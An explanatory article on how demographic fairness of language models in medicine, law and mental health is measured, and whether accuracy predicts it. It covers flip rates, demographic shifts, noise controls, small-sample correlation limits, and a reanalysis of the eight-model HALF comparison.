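# Does accuracy predict demographic fairness in language models used for law, medicine and mental health?

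## How accuracy and demographic fairness are measured

Large language models are programs that learn statistical patterns from large amounts of text and use them to answer written questions. Researchers usually rate a model by its accuracy, which they measure by giving it questions with known answers, for example from a medical licensing exam, and counting how many it gets right. Demographic fairness is a separate property that concerns whether a person's sex, ethnicity, age or similar detail changes the model's answer when that detail is irrelevant. Testing for fairness takes extra work, so developers and buyers have a reason to hope that an accurate model is also fair.

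*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025), a comparison of language models across nine fields of use, places law, medicine and mental health in its most severe class of harm, along with recruitment. Mekky and colleagues chose this class because the harm is hard to undo (a late cancer diagnosis, a wrongful imprisonment), often falls on people with little power to contest a decision, and can happen immediately. They acknowledge that the classes involve subjective judgment.

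### One case in three versions

In an invented example, a patient comes to an emergency department sweating, after two hours of chest pressure, and has a normal first ECG. The model must choose between keeping the patient for observation and sending the patient home, and the correct answer is to keep the patient. The neutral input says "a patient", and two demographic variants change only those words, to "a woman" or "a man". If the model chooses observation for "a patient" and "a man" but sends "a woman" home, an accuracy test on the neutral input records only a correct answer. Finding the changed answer requires comparing the versions.

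One case proves little, so suppose a researcher runs ten. The chest-pain patient is case 1.

| Case | Correct answer | Neutral | "A woman" | "A man" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | keep | keep | home | keep |
| 2 | keep | keep | home | keep |
| 3 | keep | keep | keep | home |
| 4, 5, 6 | keep | keep | keep | keep |
| 7 | home | home | home | home |
| 8 | keep | home | keep | home |
| 9 | keep | home | home | keep |
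| 10 | home | keep | keep | keep |

Neutral accuracy uses only the neutral column:

neutral accuracy = correct answers on neutral inputs ÷ number of neutral inputs = 7 ÷ 10 = 70%

Accuracy can flatter a model when one answer is much more common than the other. Eight of these ten patients need to stay, so a model that kept everybody would score 80% and never recognise a patient who could go home. Many studies therefore report an F1 score, which counts both kinds of error for each category:

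F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For "keep", the neutral column has six hits, one false alarm and two misses, so the F1 is 12 ÷ 15 = 0.80. For "home", it has one hit, two false alarms and one miss, so the F1 is 2 ÷ 5 = 0.40. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.60. The model that keeps everybody has higher accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.44. Some studies instead use weighted F1, which weights each category by its frequency and is 0.72 here, so readers need to check which F1 a study reports.

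The demographic shift compares the model's score on each variant with its neutral score. The model gets six of the "woman" cases right and seven of the "man" cases:

demographic shift = average of |variant score − neutral score| = (|60 − 70| + |70 − 70|) ÷ 2 = 5 percentage points

The vertical bars denote absolute value, so gains and losses both count as movement. Without them, a five-point gain on one variant and a five-point loss on another would cancel out.

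The flip rate ignores the answer key and counts changed answers. Three answers change between the neutral and "woman" columns, and two between the neutral and "man" columns:

flip rate = changed answers ÷ pairs compared = (3 + 2) ÷ 20 = 25%

For the man, one answer went from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, so his score stayed at 70% even though a fifth of his answers changed. The flip rate also depends on which versions of a case are compared. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026), an audit of models that sort emergency patients by urgency, compares the female version directly with the male one. In the table, the answers for those two versions differ in five cases out of ten, so the same model has a flip rate of 50% by that definition.

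### Noise and direction

Part of any flip rate may come from chance rather than demography, because many models choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently on two runs. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) calls the rate of these differences the instability floor, and derives its exact relation to the flip rate for a yes-or-no action. Let p be the chance that the model keeps the neutral patient and q the chance that it keeps the woman. If the model is run once on each patient, the two answers differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p), which equals the average of the two floors, 2p(1 − p) and 2q(1 − q), plus (p − q)².

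Squaring the difference makes real effects hard to see. If the model keeps the neutral patient in 50% of runs and the woman in 60%, the expected flip rate is 50%. Noise accounts for 49 of those points, and the word "woman" accounts for one. A flip rate no higher than the noise floor is therefore weak evidence of fairness.

Counting how many changes go in each direction is more informative. If demographics have no effect, the changes should go each way about equally often, and a paired statistical test can check whether they do. In the five cases where the woman and the man get different answers, the model sends the woman home three times and the man twice. Young and Matthews report this kind of figure as a ratio, here 3 to 2, or 1.5. Five cases are too few to draw a conclusion from, but a ratio based on thousands can reveal a consistent difference in how the model treats women and men.

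Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *LLMs on Trial*, a study of sentencing under Chinese criminal law. They call changed outputs inconsistency and reserve the word bias for a systematic shift in one direction, which they estimate by comparing sentence lengths across versions of the same judgment. They also measure imbalanced inaccuracy, meaning whether the model's error is larger for one group. In their hypothetical example, the real sentence is 150 months for both men and women, but the model proposes 100 months for men and 200 for women. This is a large bias against women, but comparing only the size of the errors would not reveal it, because the model is off by 50 months for both groups.

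### Altered cases and real groups

All the measures so far rest on a counterfactual test, which changes only the demographic detail and holds the rest of the case fixed. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) describes the simplest version, which adds one phrase to a short case description, such as a note that the patient needs an interpreter, and leaves symptoms and vital signs unchanged. Hu and colleagues start from real judgments and replace the sentence that states the demographic detail. Young and Matthews change both the word for the patient's gender and the first name, choosing from names common in the patient's racial group so that the apparent race stays the same.

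Both versions describe the same illness or crime, so neither is harder than the other, and a repeatable difference in the model's answers must come from the altered words. However, Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that swapping a descriptor tests only whether the model responds to that text. This is narrower than the philosophical question of how the same person would fare as a member of another group. If the chest-pain patient had lived as a man, her medical file might differ in many places that the test leaves unchanged.

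A group comparison works on real cases and sorts them by the people in them. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, use the term disaggregated evaluation for this practice of scoring a system separately for each group. Suppose a model classifies 80% of men's court cases correctly and 70% of women's:

group gap = |score for one group − score for the other| = |80 − 70| = 10 percentage points

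worst-group score = lowest score of any group = 70%

Here too the definitions vary. Mekky and colleagues report the standard deviation of the group scores, which for two groups is half the difference, so their formula would turn this 10-point gap into 5. Other group measures look past overall accuracy. Young and Matthews define these:

- The demographic parity difference is the gap in how often each group receives a given decision. If the model rates 40% of women and 45% of men as urgent, it is 5 points.
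- The equalized-odds gap is the larger of two differences, one in the share of truly urgent patients that the model catches and one in the share of other patients that it wrongly rates as urgent. With catches of 80% and 90%, and false alarms of 12% and 10%, it is 10 points.
- The calibration gap compares what later happened to patients whom the model put at the same urgency level. If the hospital admitted 30% of the women at that level and 36% of the men, the gap there is 6 points, and the measure takes the largest such gap over all levels.

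In real cases, groups can differ in more than demographics, so a gap between their scores does not show what caused it. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) proves that even the best possible predictor will generally score differently on groups whose cases differ. For example, suppose no model can score above 95% on clear cases or 60% on ambiguous ones. If 80% of one group's cases are clear but only 40% of another's are, the best attainable scores are 88% and 74%, a gap of 14 points even though the model treats every case on its merits.

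Pfohl and colleagues recommend weighting the cases so that both groups have the same mix of clear and ambiguous ones, which would remove this gap. The correction works when the same facts point to the same outcome in every group, but it can fail when they do not, or when the records are a skewed sample of the people concerned.

HALF uses both designs. Its medical exam questions and mental-health posts are counterfactual tests, while its legal part groups real European Court of Human Rights cases by the applicant's gender and age and by the state the applicant sued. A five-point demographic shift in the medical part is therefore a different kind of finding from a five-point gap in the legal part. HALF also includes BiasMedQA, a medical test that adds misleading cues such as a recent similar patient or a popular wrong opinion. The resulting drop in accuracy measures robustness to bad reasoning,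 not differences between demographic groups.

### When the answer should change

The chest-pain case was chosen so that the patient's sex should make no difference to the decision, but in many questions it should. A doctor planning a scan for a 28-year-old with lower abdominal pain should first ask whether the patient might be pregnant if she is a woman, but not if he is a man. A model that gave identical advice for both would have a flip rate of zero despite being wrong about one of them, and a model that correctly told them apart would be counted as flipping. The demographic shift is a better measure for such questions, provided that the answer key has a separate correct answer for each variant. If both variants share one answer, the better model loses points.

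Demographic details are sometimes relevant to the correct answer, and researchers handle this partly by leaving cases out. Young and Matthews exclude pregnancy, prostate and similar complaints from their gender swaps. They also note that age is a legitimate consideration in judging urgency, so removing it from the text may reduce accuracy. Hu and colleagues exclude certain crimes when they test certain details. A defendant's occupation, for example, is normally irrelevant to a sentence but may be part of the offence in a case of accepting bribes. Bellibatlu and colleagues list in advance the combinations of patient detail and clinical task for which a difference is defensible, and in which direction.

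People can also judge fairness case by case. For *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024), physicians and health equity experts rated answers to pairs of medical questions that differed in one detail of identity or context. They also judged whether the ideal answers to the two questions differed, and the equity experts were more likely than the physicians to say they did. The scoring guide for *HealMed* (2026), a multilingual medical test, penalizes both stereotyped answers and advice that is unsafe for a patient's age, sex or pregnancy.

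The law often specifies when groups may or must be treated differently. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) collects examples from American statutes and court decisions. A synagogue hiring an executive director may restrict its search to Reform Jews. A shop that forbids headwear may refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap, but it has to accommodate a hijab. Of the 37 earlier fairness benchmarks the paper reviews, 32 were built so that a model that ignored group differences could do perfectly well.

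Their alternative pairs questions where groups differ ("differ" questions) with questions where they do not ("same" questions), and gives a model two scores. DiffAware is the share of "differ" questions on which the model picks the correct group. CtxtAware is the number of correct picks on "differ" questions divided by the sum of that number and the number of times the model singles out a group on "same" questions. If a model picks the correct group on 60 of 100 "differ" questions and singles out a group 20 times on "same" questions, its DiffAware is 0.60 and its CtxtAware is 60 ÷ (60 + 20) = 0.75.

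Some distinctions remain contested because they rest on values. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) contrasts two questions about whether to raise the share of particular social groups in an occupation. It holds that a model should treat all groups alike for sewing machine operators, where representation is fairly balanced, but that a deliberate effort to raise some groups' share is justified for university teachers. A reader who rejects affirmative action would mark the second answer differently. This problem arises less often in clinical and legal tests, but a fairness score always depends on someone's decision about which differences are legitimate.

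### What it means for accuracy to predict fairness

A hospital choosing among ten models wants to know whether the more accurate ones are also the fairer ones. The usual evidence is a rank correlation, Spearman's rho, which runs from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order). If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n the number of models, then, without ties:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

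If four models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on accuracy and 2, 1, 3, 4 on fairness, Spearman's rho between the two rankings is 1 − 12 ÷ 60 = 0.8.

A correlation across models cannot show a developer whether making one model more accurate will also make it fairer. Models differ in size, training text, maker and safety training all at once, and a company that spends heavily on accuracy may also spend heavily on fairness. The two scores would then rise together even if neither affected the other. The developer needs an experiment that changes one model and measures its accuracy and fairness before and after.

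A regulator or hospital board may ask the stricter question of whether a high accuracy score justifies using a model without a fairness test. Even a perfect rank correlation would not justify this, because ranks do not show how large the unfairness is. Suppose five models, ordered from least to most accurate, have demographic shifts of 12, 10, 9, 8 and 7 points. Rho is 1, but the most accurate model still shifts by seven points when the patient's description changes. Approving a model therefore requires a limit on the amount of unfairness. Young and Matthews, for example, set their limits before testing, attributing a flip rate below 5% to chance and treating one above 15% as a sign of systematic bias.

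Using accuracy to judge fairness makes it a proxy, a score that stands in for a quantity nobody measured. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that even these often measure safety through a chain of proxies, so halving a toxicity score, for example, may not halve the harm to anyone. Capability benchmarks, which test knowledge or reasoning, are one step further removed. To predict from an exam result whether a model would treat a woman with chest pain fairly, one has to assume that exam accuracy tracks fairness on test cases and that fairness on test cases carries over to real patients.

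## What the arithmetic of the measures forces

Some links between accuracy and fairness hold for every possible model because researchers compute both scores from the same answers. A correlation from this shared arithmetic is not evidence of how a model treats people, so readers have to exclude it before asking whether accuracy predicts fairness.

### Very weak and very strong models

Suppose a model's scores on two groups average m, written as a fraction between 0 and 1. Their standard deviation (half the gap) is also the distance from either score to the average. Neither score can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so:

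standard deviation between two groups ≤ the smaller of m and 1 − m

A model that averages 50% across two groups could score 0% on one and 100% on the other, a standard deviation of 50 points. At an average of 10%, the most unequal scores possible are 0% and 20%, so the standard deviation cannot exceed 10 points. The limit is the same at an average of 90%, where the most unequal scores are 80% and 100%. Weak and strong models can therefore look fairer than middling ones for reasons unrelated to demographics. In the legal test run by Mekky and colleagues, for instance, the weakest models had the smallest gaps.

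Real models rarely come near the limit, but when a model gives nearly everyone the same answer, changing a demographic detail is unlikely to change that answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, asked a small Llama model whether each of 100 patients needed resources such as laboratory tests or a specialist referral. It answered yes for 99 of them. Swapping the patients' gender was unlikely to flip many of these answers, so a low flip rate on that question is not evidence of good judgment.

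At the top of the scale, accuracy limits the flip rate. If two versions of a case share one correct answer, the model's answers can differ only when at least one of them is wrong:

flip rate ≤ error rate on neutral inputs + error rate on variants

A model that gets 95% right on both versions of the questions cannot flip more than 10% of its answers, while one that gets 60% right could flip 80%. High accuracy on both versions therefore guarantees a degree of fairness, but confirming that accuracy still requires running the fairness test. The guarantee also covers only the questions in that test. As models approach full marks on an exam, their answers to it can show less unfairness, even if they could still be very unfair in harder cases on a ward.

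Confidence can hide a bias in the same way. Yang and colleagues gave models short professional biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. They measured the model's leaning in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. That shift takes a model from 50% to 38% if it was undecided, but only from 99% to 98.4% if it was nearly sure. Most answers were far from 50%, so for the larger of the two models the gender swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a harmless rewording did. The shift in log-odds was almost as large in that model (0.49) as in the other, which was a quarter of its size (0.52).

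### Scores that contain accuracy

Worst-group accuracy is a popular fairness score because it draws attention to the people a model serves worst. For two equally large groups, it equals the average accuracy minus half the accuracy gap between them. A model that averages 90% with a 10-point gap scores 85%, and a model that averages 60% with no gap scores 60%, so the less equal model scores 25 points higher.

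This coupling shaped one of the best-known findings on the subject. Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), tested 30 models on 16 core tasks, mostly question answering and text classification. To measure fairness, they rewrote test questions into African American English or replaced terms that indicated race or gender. A model earned credit for a question only if it answered every version correctly, and the original always counted as one of the versions. Its fairness score therefore could not exceed its accuracy:

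HELM fairness = accuracy − share of questions right in the original but wrong in another version

Only the subtracted share concerns fairness. In the invented example below, that share has a rank correlation of exactly 0 with accuracy, yet the fairness score ranks the five models in the same order as accuracy does (a rank correlation of 1).

| Model | Accuracy | Right in the original, wrong in another version | HELM-style fairness |
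|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| B | 60% | 6% | 54% |
| C | 70% | 4% | 66% |
| D | 80% | 2% | 78% |
| E | 90% | 5% | 85% |

The models differ by 40 points in accuracy but by only 4 in how much accuracy they lose when the inputs are altered, so accuracy determines their order on the fairness score. Accuracy predicts that order less well when the losses are large. HELM calculates its robustness score the same way, but with typing errors and similar damage to the text. On one reading task, the third most accurate model had an accuracy of 72.6% but a robustness score of 38.9%.

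In HELM, Liang and colleagues reported that accuracy and fairness were extremely strongly correlated across all their tasks. They attributed this in part to their choice of measure, but still found the fairness result surprising. They also noted cases where the most accurate model was not the fairest. Two of their other measures showed disparities between groups. The most accurate model predicted tweets by White Americans better than tweets by African Americans (1.506 versus 2.114 bits per byte, where lower is better). Models with higher fairness scores also tended to mention men and women less evenly in the text they wrote, with an average correlation above 0.5. Citing HELM as evidence that accurate models are fair therefore relies on the only one of these three measures that has accuracy built in.

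The same problem also occurs outside fairness. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) compares two measures of how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Across chat models, the Brier score, which also rewards a model for being right, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. A measure that isolates the mismatch had a correlation of only 20.1%.

### Changes that cancel

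Demographic shift avoids this coupling by subtracting the neutral score, but opposite changes cancel out, as they did for the man in the ten-case table. If fifty of 1,000 answers turn wrong and fifty turn right, the demographic shift is zero but the flip rate is 10%. In a multiple-choice test, the flip rate may be even higher, because a change from one wrong answer to another counts as a flip but does not change accuracy.

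Flips on this scale do occur. When *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) added short demographic descriptions to clinical questions, 1,097 of 5,400 pairs of answers differed (20.3%). Four of the six models mostly moved towards more aggressive care, while DeepSeek mostly swapped one option for another of similar intensity. The test was deliberately artificial, so the 20.3% does not estimate how often answers would change in a clinic, and part of it may be noise.

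Counting flips by direction, as Young and Matthews do, recovers some of the information that accuracy loses, but opposite errors can still cancel out. If a model under-treats women with chest pain and over-treats women with abdominal pain, the two errors offset each other in a total over both complaints. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn of this weakness in directional tests. Splitting the cases by complaint or crime helps, but leaves fewer cases in each comparison.

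### Noise that passes for bias

A demographic shift can also appear where there is no bias. Suppose that a share f of n answers changes between right and wrong at random, with gains and losses equally likely. The net change behaves like a walk of f × n random steps, which typically ends about √(f × n) steps from its start. Dividing by n turns this into a share of the questions, and the average size of such a bell-shaped quantity is about 0.8 times its standard deviation:

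expected absolute change in accuracy ≈ 0.8 × √(f ÷ n)

If 10% of answers change at random on a test of 308 questions, this is 0.8 × √(0.10 ÷ 308) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. Adding more demographic variants does not help, because the demographic shift averages absolute values and random gains cannot offset random losses. The figure falls only with more questions or steadier answers:

| Answers that change at random | 100 questions | 308 questions | 1,000 questions |
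|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 points | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| 10% | 2.5 points | 1.4 points | 0.8 points |
| 20% | 3.6 points | 2.0 points | 1.1 points |

Noise can also create a correlation between accuracy and fairness. If accurate models give steadier answers, the best model in a comparison might change 2% of its answers at random and the worst 20%. Even if neither model were biased, these random changes would produce demographic shifts of 0.6 and 2.0 points on 308 questions, and the more accurate model would look three times as fair.

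A model's size or maker does not always predict how consistent its decisions are. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran six models repeatedly on identical patients and found that between 2.5% and 23.7% of paired decisions differed. The two smallest models of known size were at opposite ends of that range. This noise could produce a false correlation in one set of models and hide a real one in another. The amount of noise also depends on the decision. In the study's main model, 2.2% of pairs differed on whether to escalate to intensive care, but 17.9% differed on whether to urge caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the researchers had given the model no criteria.

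Researchers can reduce this randomness by setting a model to choose its most probable word every time. This removed the disagreement entirely for three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, though a model they reached over the internet still gave inconsistent answers occasionally. But a model that gives repeatable answers may still change them after any rewording, whether or not the new words concern demographics. To separate the effect of demographics from the effect of rewording, researchers need a control in which they reword the case in a way that shouldn't affect the answer and count how often the answer changes.

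Yang and colleagues ran this control on 919 diagnostic questions from MedQA, a medical exam dataset, after removing questions in which gender mattered. In a small DeepSeek model, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of answers and rewording one sentence changed 14.1%, which was not significantly different. In a model roughly nine times larger, the gender swap changed 7.4% and the rewording 6.0%, a small difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.038).

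These four numbers show how much the control can matter to the relation between capability and fairness. The raw flip rate halves from the smaller model to the larger, but the excess over rewording goes from 0.8 points to 1.4. Most of the apparent improvement in fairness arises because the larger model changes its answers less often whatever is changed in the text. Two models from different families cannot establish a trend, and nobody has tested whether the two excesses differ.

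The rewording has to change about as much text as the demographic edit does. When Yang and colleagues reworded 60% of the text instead of 5%, the flip rate on one triage question rose from 6% to 14%. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a heavy rewrite would therefore make the swap look harmless, and a long demographic description would look harmful if the rewrite were light.

They then applied the control to *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), in which Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues altered the gender or writing style in clinical cases and put the same triage questions to models and clinicians. The original analysis found that these changes influenced models more than clinicians. In the new analysis, which used two Llama models, 5 of 120 tests remained significant, all for emotionally colourful language in the smaller model and none for gender. Repeating the unchanged question would not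 have been a sufficient control. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the effect of the alteration exceeded the variation from repetition, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of rewording.

A control this strict might hide real bias. Yang and colleagues checked for this by swapping the gender and asking the models whether the patient was male, and the method detected the difference easily. It also detected the lean in the professor-and-nurse biographies. But 100 cases is a small sample, and a rewording may accidentally change the medical meaning, which means a real effect must be larger to be detected. In simulations, the flip rate also almost always missed moderate effects that measures based on the model's probabilities detected.

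*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) used a different control. It kept only cases in which most clinicians gave the same verdict before and after the rewrite, so that an unnoticed change in the medical content could not explain a change in the model's answer. One model still lost 11.5 points of accuracy when the patient used colourful language. This control does not rule out the possibility that the model would react to any edit.

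Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, matched the random numbers the models used for each pair of patients, so that random word choice was less likely to make their results differ. They also used two names for each group, because a single name may have its own associations. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of the 1,386 comparisons in their larger study showed a difference. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out differences of more than one point on a ten-point pain scale, but in their smaller study they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

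### How much eight models can show

A researcher with sound fairness scores still needs enough models to compare. Eight models, the number in Mekky and colleagues' comparison, can fall into 40,320 different orders. If accuracy and fairness were unrelated, every order would be equally likely, and quite high rank correlations would turn up by luck. For a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, counting both positive and negative correlations, rho has to reach about 0.74. In the formula for rho, that means the squared rank differences may add up to no more than 22:

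rho = 1 − 6 × 22 ÷ (8 × 63) = 0.738

A rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant with six models, 0.65 with ten and 0.45 with twenty. Results near the threshold can lose significance with a little more data. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared how two models ranked six clinical decisions by noisiness. With six runs per case, the correlation was 0.89 and significant (p = 0.033). Four more runs lowered it to 0.83, which was no longer significant (p = 0.058), and they withdrew the pattern they had reported.

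When the threshold for significance is this high, the lack of a significant correlation is hard to interpret. If the true correlation were 0.5, a comparison of eight models would reach significance only about one time in five. An observed correlation of exactly zero would be compatible with true values from roughly −0.7 to 0.7. Noise in the fairness scores also pulls correlations towards zero. If half the variation in those scores were noise, a true correlation of 0.8 would show up as about 0.57, well short of significance. A finding that accuracy "does not predict" fairness in eight models therefore usually means that eight models were too few to tell.

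A researcher who computes a separate correlation for each of twelve unrelated tasks also has a 46% chance of finding at least one significant correlation by luck alone. Models from one company tend to share training text and methods, so eight models from three companies may amount to fewer than eight independent observations.

### Two hypotheses about capable models

Apart from these effects, there are two main reasons to expect a real connection between accuracy and fairness, and they point in opposite directions. One reason to expect fairness to improve with accuracy is that a capable model bases its answers on the facts that matter. If it can recognize a heart attack from sweating and two hours of chest pressure, the word "woman" has little effect on its answer. A weaker model that can't reliably interpret the symptoms is more likely to fall back on superficial associations.

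A capable model also learns the biases in its training text. Medical records contain real inequalities. Young and Matthews cite an emergency-department study in which women with pain scores similar to men's received opioids less often (45% against 56%). A model that gets better at predicting what doctors write may also get better at predicting whom they under-treat. Mekky and colleagues suggest that greater legal ability may similarly amplify a model's sensitivity to demographics.

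Ren and colleagues present both ideas as rival intuitions and consider neither reliable without measurement. In their version of the optimistic argument, a model that understands racism better can follow an instruction not to be racist. But fairness then depends on someone giving that instruction, or training the model to behave as if they had, because a model can know that sex is irrelevant to a decision and still take it into account.

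The first hypothesis would have to deliver counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. A prediction about a person meets this definition if it would stay the same had the person's protected attribute been different and their unobserved background unchanged. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) adapts this to language models by changing only the demographic words in a prompt and requiring similar behaviour, though not identical wording. It argues that the usual methods of training models on rewards do not enforce this property. That is a problem for the optimistic view, because a developer who rewards good answers cannot then assume that equal treatment will follow.

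Which hypothesis fits may depend on where the correct answers come from. In a medical exam, experts set the answer according to the patient's condition. If a woman and a man have the same condition, the answer is the same, and a model that gets both versions of the question right treats them identically. In many legal tests, the correct answer is whatever a court decided. Suppose judges gave a woman 10 months and a man 12 for the same offence in the same circumstances. A model that proposes 10 and 12 matches the record perfectly. One that proposes 11 for both treats them equally but is wrong by a month each time. Because accuracy is measured against the unequal sentences, any model more accurate than this one has to be less fair.

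Earlier machine-learning research often found similar trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. Liang and colleagues did not think their strong positive correlation contradicted that research, since they had measured fairness differently and in a different setting. Both hypotheses can also be true of the same model. Suppose a weak model gives a woman and a man different answers in 200 of 1,000 paired cases, of which 102 disadvantage the woman and 98 the man. A stronger model differs in only 60 cases, but 45 of them disadvantage the woman and 15 the man. The flip rate has fallen from 20% to 6%, as the first hypothesis predicts, while the net disadvantage to women has grown from 4 cases to 30, as the second predicts. The stronger model would therefore look fairer in a study that reports only flip rates, but more biased in one that reports only net disadvantage.

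## One comparison of eight models across domains

HALF, the comparison of eight models by Mekky and colleagues, contains the most direct statement that accuracy is a poor guide to fairness, under the heading "Performance Does Not Predict Fairness." Its evidence is mostly individual models that are accurate but unfair, or inaccurate but fair. One accurate but unfair model shows that accuracy doesn't guarantee fairness, but most accurate models might still be fairer than most inaccurate ones. Mekky and colleagues do not report a correlation, but the tables in their appendix contain the numbers needed to calculate one for each dataset.

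### How HALF scores a model

Four of the eight models are closed (Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini). The other four have weights that anyone can download (DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's LLaMA models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters). All eight date from mid-2025 or earlier.

The twelve datasets cover nine fields. In the overall score, the severe class (medicine, law, mental health and recruitment) has a weight of 3, education, recommendation and translation have a weight of 2, and summarization and chatbots have a weight of 1. Six of the twelve datasets are in the severe class, so it makes up two-thirds of the total weight. Mekky and colleagues accept that a hospital or a school could reasonably choose other weights and get a different ranking.

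Five of the datasets concern medicine, law or mental health:

- MedBullets has 308 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Mekky and colleagues made the patient's gender neutral, then added one of six descriptions that combine a gender with "Western", "Arab" or "Asian".
- For BiasMedQA, Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models*, took 1,273 licensing-exam questions and added sentences that point to a wrong answer.
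- The court cases come from the European Court of Human Rights. Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022), in *FairLex*, recorded the state that each applicant sued and, where possible, the applicant's gender and age. The model reads the facts of a case and lists the articles of the human rights convention that the state violated.
- CAMS contains 5,051 Reddit posts, which Garg, Saxena and colleagues (2022), in *CAMS*, labelled with the main cause of the writer's distress.
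- SAD contains 6,850 short messages, which Mauriello, Simon and colleagues, in *SAD*, sorted into nine kinds of everyday stress.

For the two mental-health datasets, Mekky and colleagues removed demographic cues from the text and then described the writer to the model, using 18 combinations of gender, ethnicity and age.

Each dataset has its own raw measure, such as the demographic shift on MedBullets or the flip rate in recruitment. To combine them, HALF compares each model with the average of all eight. When a lower value is better, the formula is:

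z = (model's shift − average shift) ÷ standard deviation of the eight shifts

fairness score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^z)

A model with an average shift scores 0.5, and smaller shifts bring the score closer to 1. The score depends on which other models are in the comparison. On BiasMedQA, for example, GPT-4.1 loses 6.1 points and scores 0.48. Without DeepSeek-V3, which loses far more than any other model, GPT-4.1 would score 0.24 for the same loss.

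The scores also don't show how large the shifts are. GPT-4.1 scores 0.10 on CAMS with a shift of 2.4 points, while LLaMA-8B scores 0.12 on SAD with a shift of 14.6 points. On MedBullets, the eight models' shifts differ by at most one point, but their scores range from 0.18 to 0.81.

The "unweighted" column in HALF's overall results should be the plain average of each model's scores, but it lists 76.3 for Claude 4, whose listed scores average about 60.9. Mekky and colleagues rely on this column to argue that harm weights change the ranking, so the raw shifts are safer evidence than the totals.

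### The correlation in each dataset

The last column of this table is calculated from the numbers in HALF's appendix rather than reported there. It compares each model's neutral accuracy with its average shift or gap. A negative value means more accurate models have smaller shifts or gaps, as the optimistic hypothesis predicts.

| Dataset | What differs between versions | Neutral score | Shift or gap, in points | Rank correlation |
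|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedBullets | patient's gender and ethnicity | 19–84% | 0.8–1.8 | −0.88 |
| CAMS | writer's gender, ethnicity and age | 9–45% | 0.2–2.4 | −0.51 |
| BiasMedQA | a misleading hint | 24–92% | 1.9–14.4 | −0.24 |
| SAD | writer's gender, ethnicity and age | 44–67% | 0.3–14.6 | −0.19 |
| Court cases | the cases themselves | 12–60% | 1.3–6.9 | +0.71 |

With eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.74 in either direction to be significant, and only the one for MedBullets does. The court-case correlation uses the F1 scores that Mekky and colleagues quote, which come from the comparison of defendant states. Using the average of all three court comparisons instead raises it to +0.80, which is also significant. HALF therefore contains one strong correlation in each direction, and both need a closer look.

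### Medicine

MedBullets is HALF's only medical test of demographic bias. The average shift is 0.8 points for Claude 4, 0.9 for o4-mini, 1.1 for GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3, 1.5 for GPT-4.1 and LLaMA-8B, 1.6 for LLaMA-1B and 1.8 for LLaMA-3B. These differences are very small, since each of the 308 questions counts for about 0.3 points. In three of the six variants, Claude 4's score is within one question of its neutral score.

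Chance alone could produce such shifts. By the formula for random changes, they would appear if 3% of Claude 4's answers and 16% of LLaMA-3B's switched between right and wrong at random. Yang and colleagues measured similar rates after harmless rewording, so the correlation of −0.88 may show only that better models give steadier answers. LLaMA-1B, one of the eight models, also had little ability to test, since its 19% accuracy is about what guessing would achieve on questions with five options.

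A model's score can also shift from neutral without any difference between groups. Claude 4 scored below neutral in all six variants, and GPT-4.1 scored above neutral in five. If every description lowers a model's score by the same amount, no group is worse off than another. Such a shift may come from adding any extra phrase to the question, or from a neutral score that was unusually high by chance.

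Comparing men with women directly removes this common effect, and the correlation with accuracy then falls to −0.43. LLaMA-8B, which answered only 32% of the neutral questions correctly, has the smallest gap between the sexes (0.1 points). DeepSeek-V3 has the largest, at 3.0 points in favour of men. Its score rose in all three male variants and fell in all three female ones, yet its average shift is an unremarkable 1.1. The gap amounts to about nine questions, and one such gap among eight models could be due to chance, but a fairness test should look for this kind of pattern.

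DeepSeek-V3 is also HALF's main example of an accurate but biased model, but for a different reason. It answered 77.5% of the neutral BiasMedQA questions correctly, and its accuracy fell by an average of 14.4 points when the questions contained a misleading sentence. The largest drop, 25 points, came from a sentence that presented a wrong answer as the diagnosis doctors make most often. The sentence closest to a demographic cue mentions that the patient's culture commonly uses herbal remedies, but it names no group and, like the others, includes a wrong answer.

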